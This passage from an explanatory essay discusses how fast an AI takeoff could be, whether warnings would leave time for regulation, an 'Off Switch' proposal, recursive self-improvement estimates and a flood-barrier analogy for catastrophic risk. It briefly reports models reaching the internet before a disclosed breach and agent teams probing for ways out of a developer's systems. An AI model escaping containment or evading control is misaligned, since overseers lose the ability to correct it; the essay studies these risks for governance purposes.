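Even in a five-year takeoff, a warning would have to come in the first 14 months to leave time for rules that took as long as the grid standards. A takeoff of days would leave time only for measures that somebody could order and carry out at once, such as shutting down a data centre. A company can order a shutdown much faster than a legislature can. But eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, its staff had noticed models reaching the internet, so even a company that can act quickly may be slow to recognise that it needs to.

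Preparation can shorten the delays. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. This would include ways to monitor the specialised chips that developers need. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want a halt, but they argue that even people who don't should want the world to be able to stop if it chooses to.

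If an Off Switch were already in place, somebody would only have to decide to use it after a warning. Similarly, TSA moved quickly after Colonial because Congress had given it emergency powers twenty years earlier. But governments would have to build the switch before the warning, when there is the least pressure to do so, and they would have to trust whoever controlled it.

### How fast could a takeoff be?

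The length of a takeoff depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. If each generation of AI helped to produce a better one sooner, progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out that this would happen if the product of three numbers were greater than 1. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

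- **The return to research** measures how fast algorithms improve as research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort going into them has also roughly tripled, so they set this number at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities** is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
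- **The effect of AI's abilities on research** is how much more productive AI research becomes with each extra point on the index. It is the hardest of the three to measure.

For the product to reach 1, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6 (6.5 times 0.09), so an improvement of 10 units leads to roughly another 6, then 3.6, and the effect fades.

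They treat this reassurance as tentative. The 9% is based partly on people's impressions of their own productivity, and it appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI is doing more of the work, but it could also mean that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. In that case, the return to research would be below 1 and the threshold would be above 15%.

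A lack of computing power for experiments or of good data could also hold progress back, as could tasks that still need human judgement. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at everything else. A takeoff confined to AI research would not by itself give anyone the power to overcome all opposition.

The calculation shows under what condition progress would accelerate, but not how long the takeoff would last. To see how much this matters, suppose that a takeoff requires algorithms to double in efficiency ten times, that the first doubling takes eight months, close to the recent rate, and that a warning comes after the fifth doubling.

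| How long each doubling takes | All ten doublings | Time left after the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 80 months | 40 months |
| 20% less than the last | 36 months | 9 months |
| Half as long as the last | 16 months | 15 days |

Under strong acceleration, a warning that comes halfway through the technical progress leaves only 3% of the time. The first 14 months of that takeoff would include just three doublings and might look like a fairly ordinary period of rapid improvement. Ten doublings is an arbitrary choice, but under any steady acceleration, the weaker systems that are supposed to provide warnings exist for less and less time.

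It may also be hard to tell that such a process has begun. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI development has become self-amplifying. Companies can also produce rapid progress by buying more computers. If a better model takes months to affect the research behind its successor, self-amplification will take longer to show in the results.

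Better measurements could help with this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR (2026), which employs two of these researchers, wants to know whether to expect an acceleration so that it can forecast the abilities of future systems. The published figures would be indicators in Kingdon's sense and, like other indicators, may not move governments by themselves.

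### When experience cannot correct the estimate

The careful planner with her flood barrier shows how a fatal first disaster changes the problem. She expected one flood in 50 years and gave up the barrier after ten quiet ones, because it cost 1 unit a year and a flood would cost only 60. Now suppose that a flood would cost 60,000 and destroy the town for good. After *t* quiet years, the expected yearly saving from the barrier is

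60,000 / (50 + *t*).

This is 1,200 units at the start, 1,000 after ten quiet years and 400 after a hundred. The barrier remains worth its cost until 59,950 quiet years have passed, so the planner has reason to start paying before any flood and to keep paying through any ordinary run of quiet years.

But she can no longer find out that she was too optimistic. In the original example, a flood raised her estimate and she could act on it. Here, any records she is alive to read contain no floods, so her estimate can only fall. She also can't see whether the barrier works, because its first real test would be a flood that destroys the town if the barrier fails.

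A neighbour might think such floods come once in a million years and consider the barrier a waste. A century without a flood would do little to settle the neighbour's disagreement with the planner. The planner initially gave a flood-free century a one in three chance, while the neighbour was almost sure of one. A flood-free century is therefore about three times as likely if the neighbour is right, which is weak evidence given how far apart their views are.

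The next table shows how the barrier's expected yearly saving depends on two starting assumptions. The barrier is worth its cost of 1 unit wherever the saving is above 1.

| Assumed chance of a flood each year | Barrier has a 50% chance of working | 10% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 600 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

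Everyone in the table agrees about the size of the loss but reaches a different conclusion from someone else who agrees. Similarly, people who agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible can still disagree about how likely that is and whether a given defence would prevent it.

A very large loss does not justify every precaution. Someone who accepted a thousand warnings of this kind without checking them would spend 1,000 units a year, and Mazur judged about four in ten prominent health warnings invalid. Some defences also cost far more than 1 unit. Halting the most advanced AI research, for example, would mean giving up or delaying medical and economic benefits. A defence that cost 1,000 units a year would not be worthwhile even in the table's most favourable case. A defence can also make matters worse, as when a developer in Tan's model rushes to deploy its AI because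 it considers itself the safest.

Bostrom argues that people have to act on their best current estimate, even if it later proves wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but it was a real risk given what people knew then, and they could not have safely tested it by setting off a bomb.

Research on whether AI progress is accelerating can improve estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is, but it is harder to estimate how well defences would work. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against, which is one reason they prefer a halt. Developers can test their defences on existing models, as OpenAI did when it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its systems. How much these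 tests reveal about defending against a superintelligence depends on how closely it would resemble earlier systems, and people who expect a fast takeoff tend to think the last few steps of development would change AI the most.
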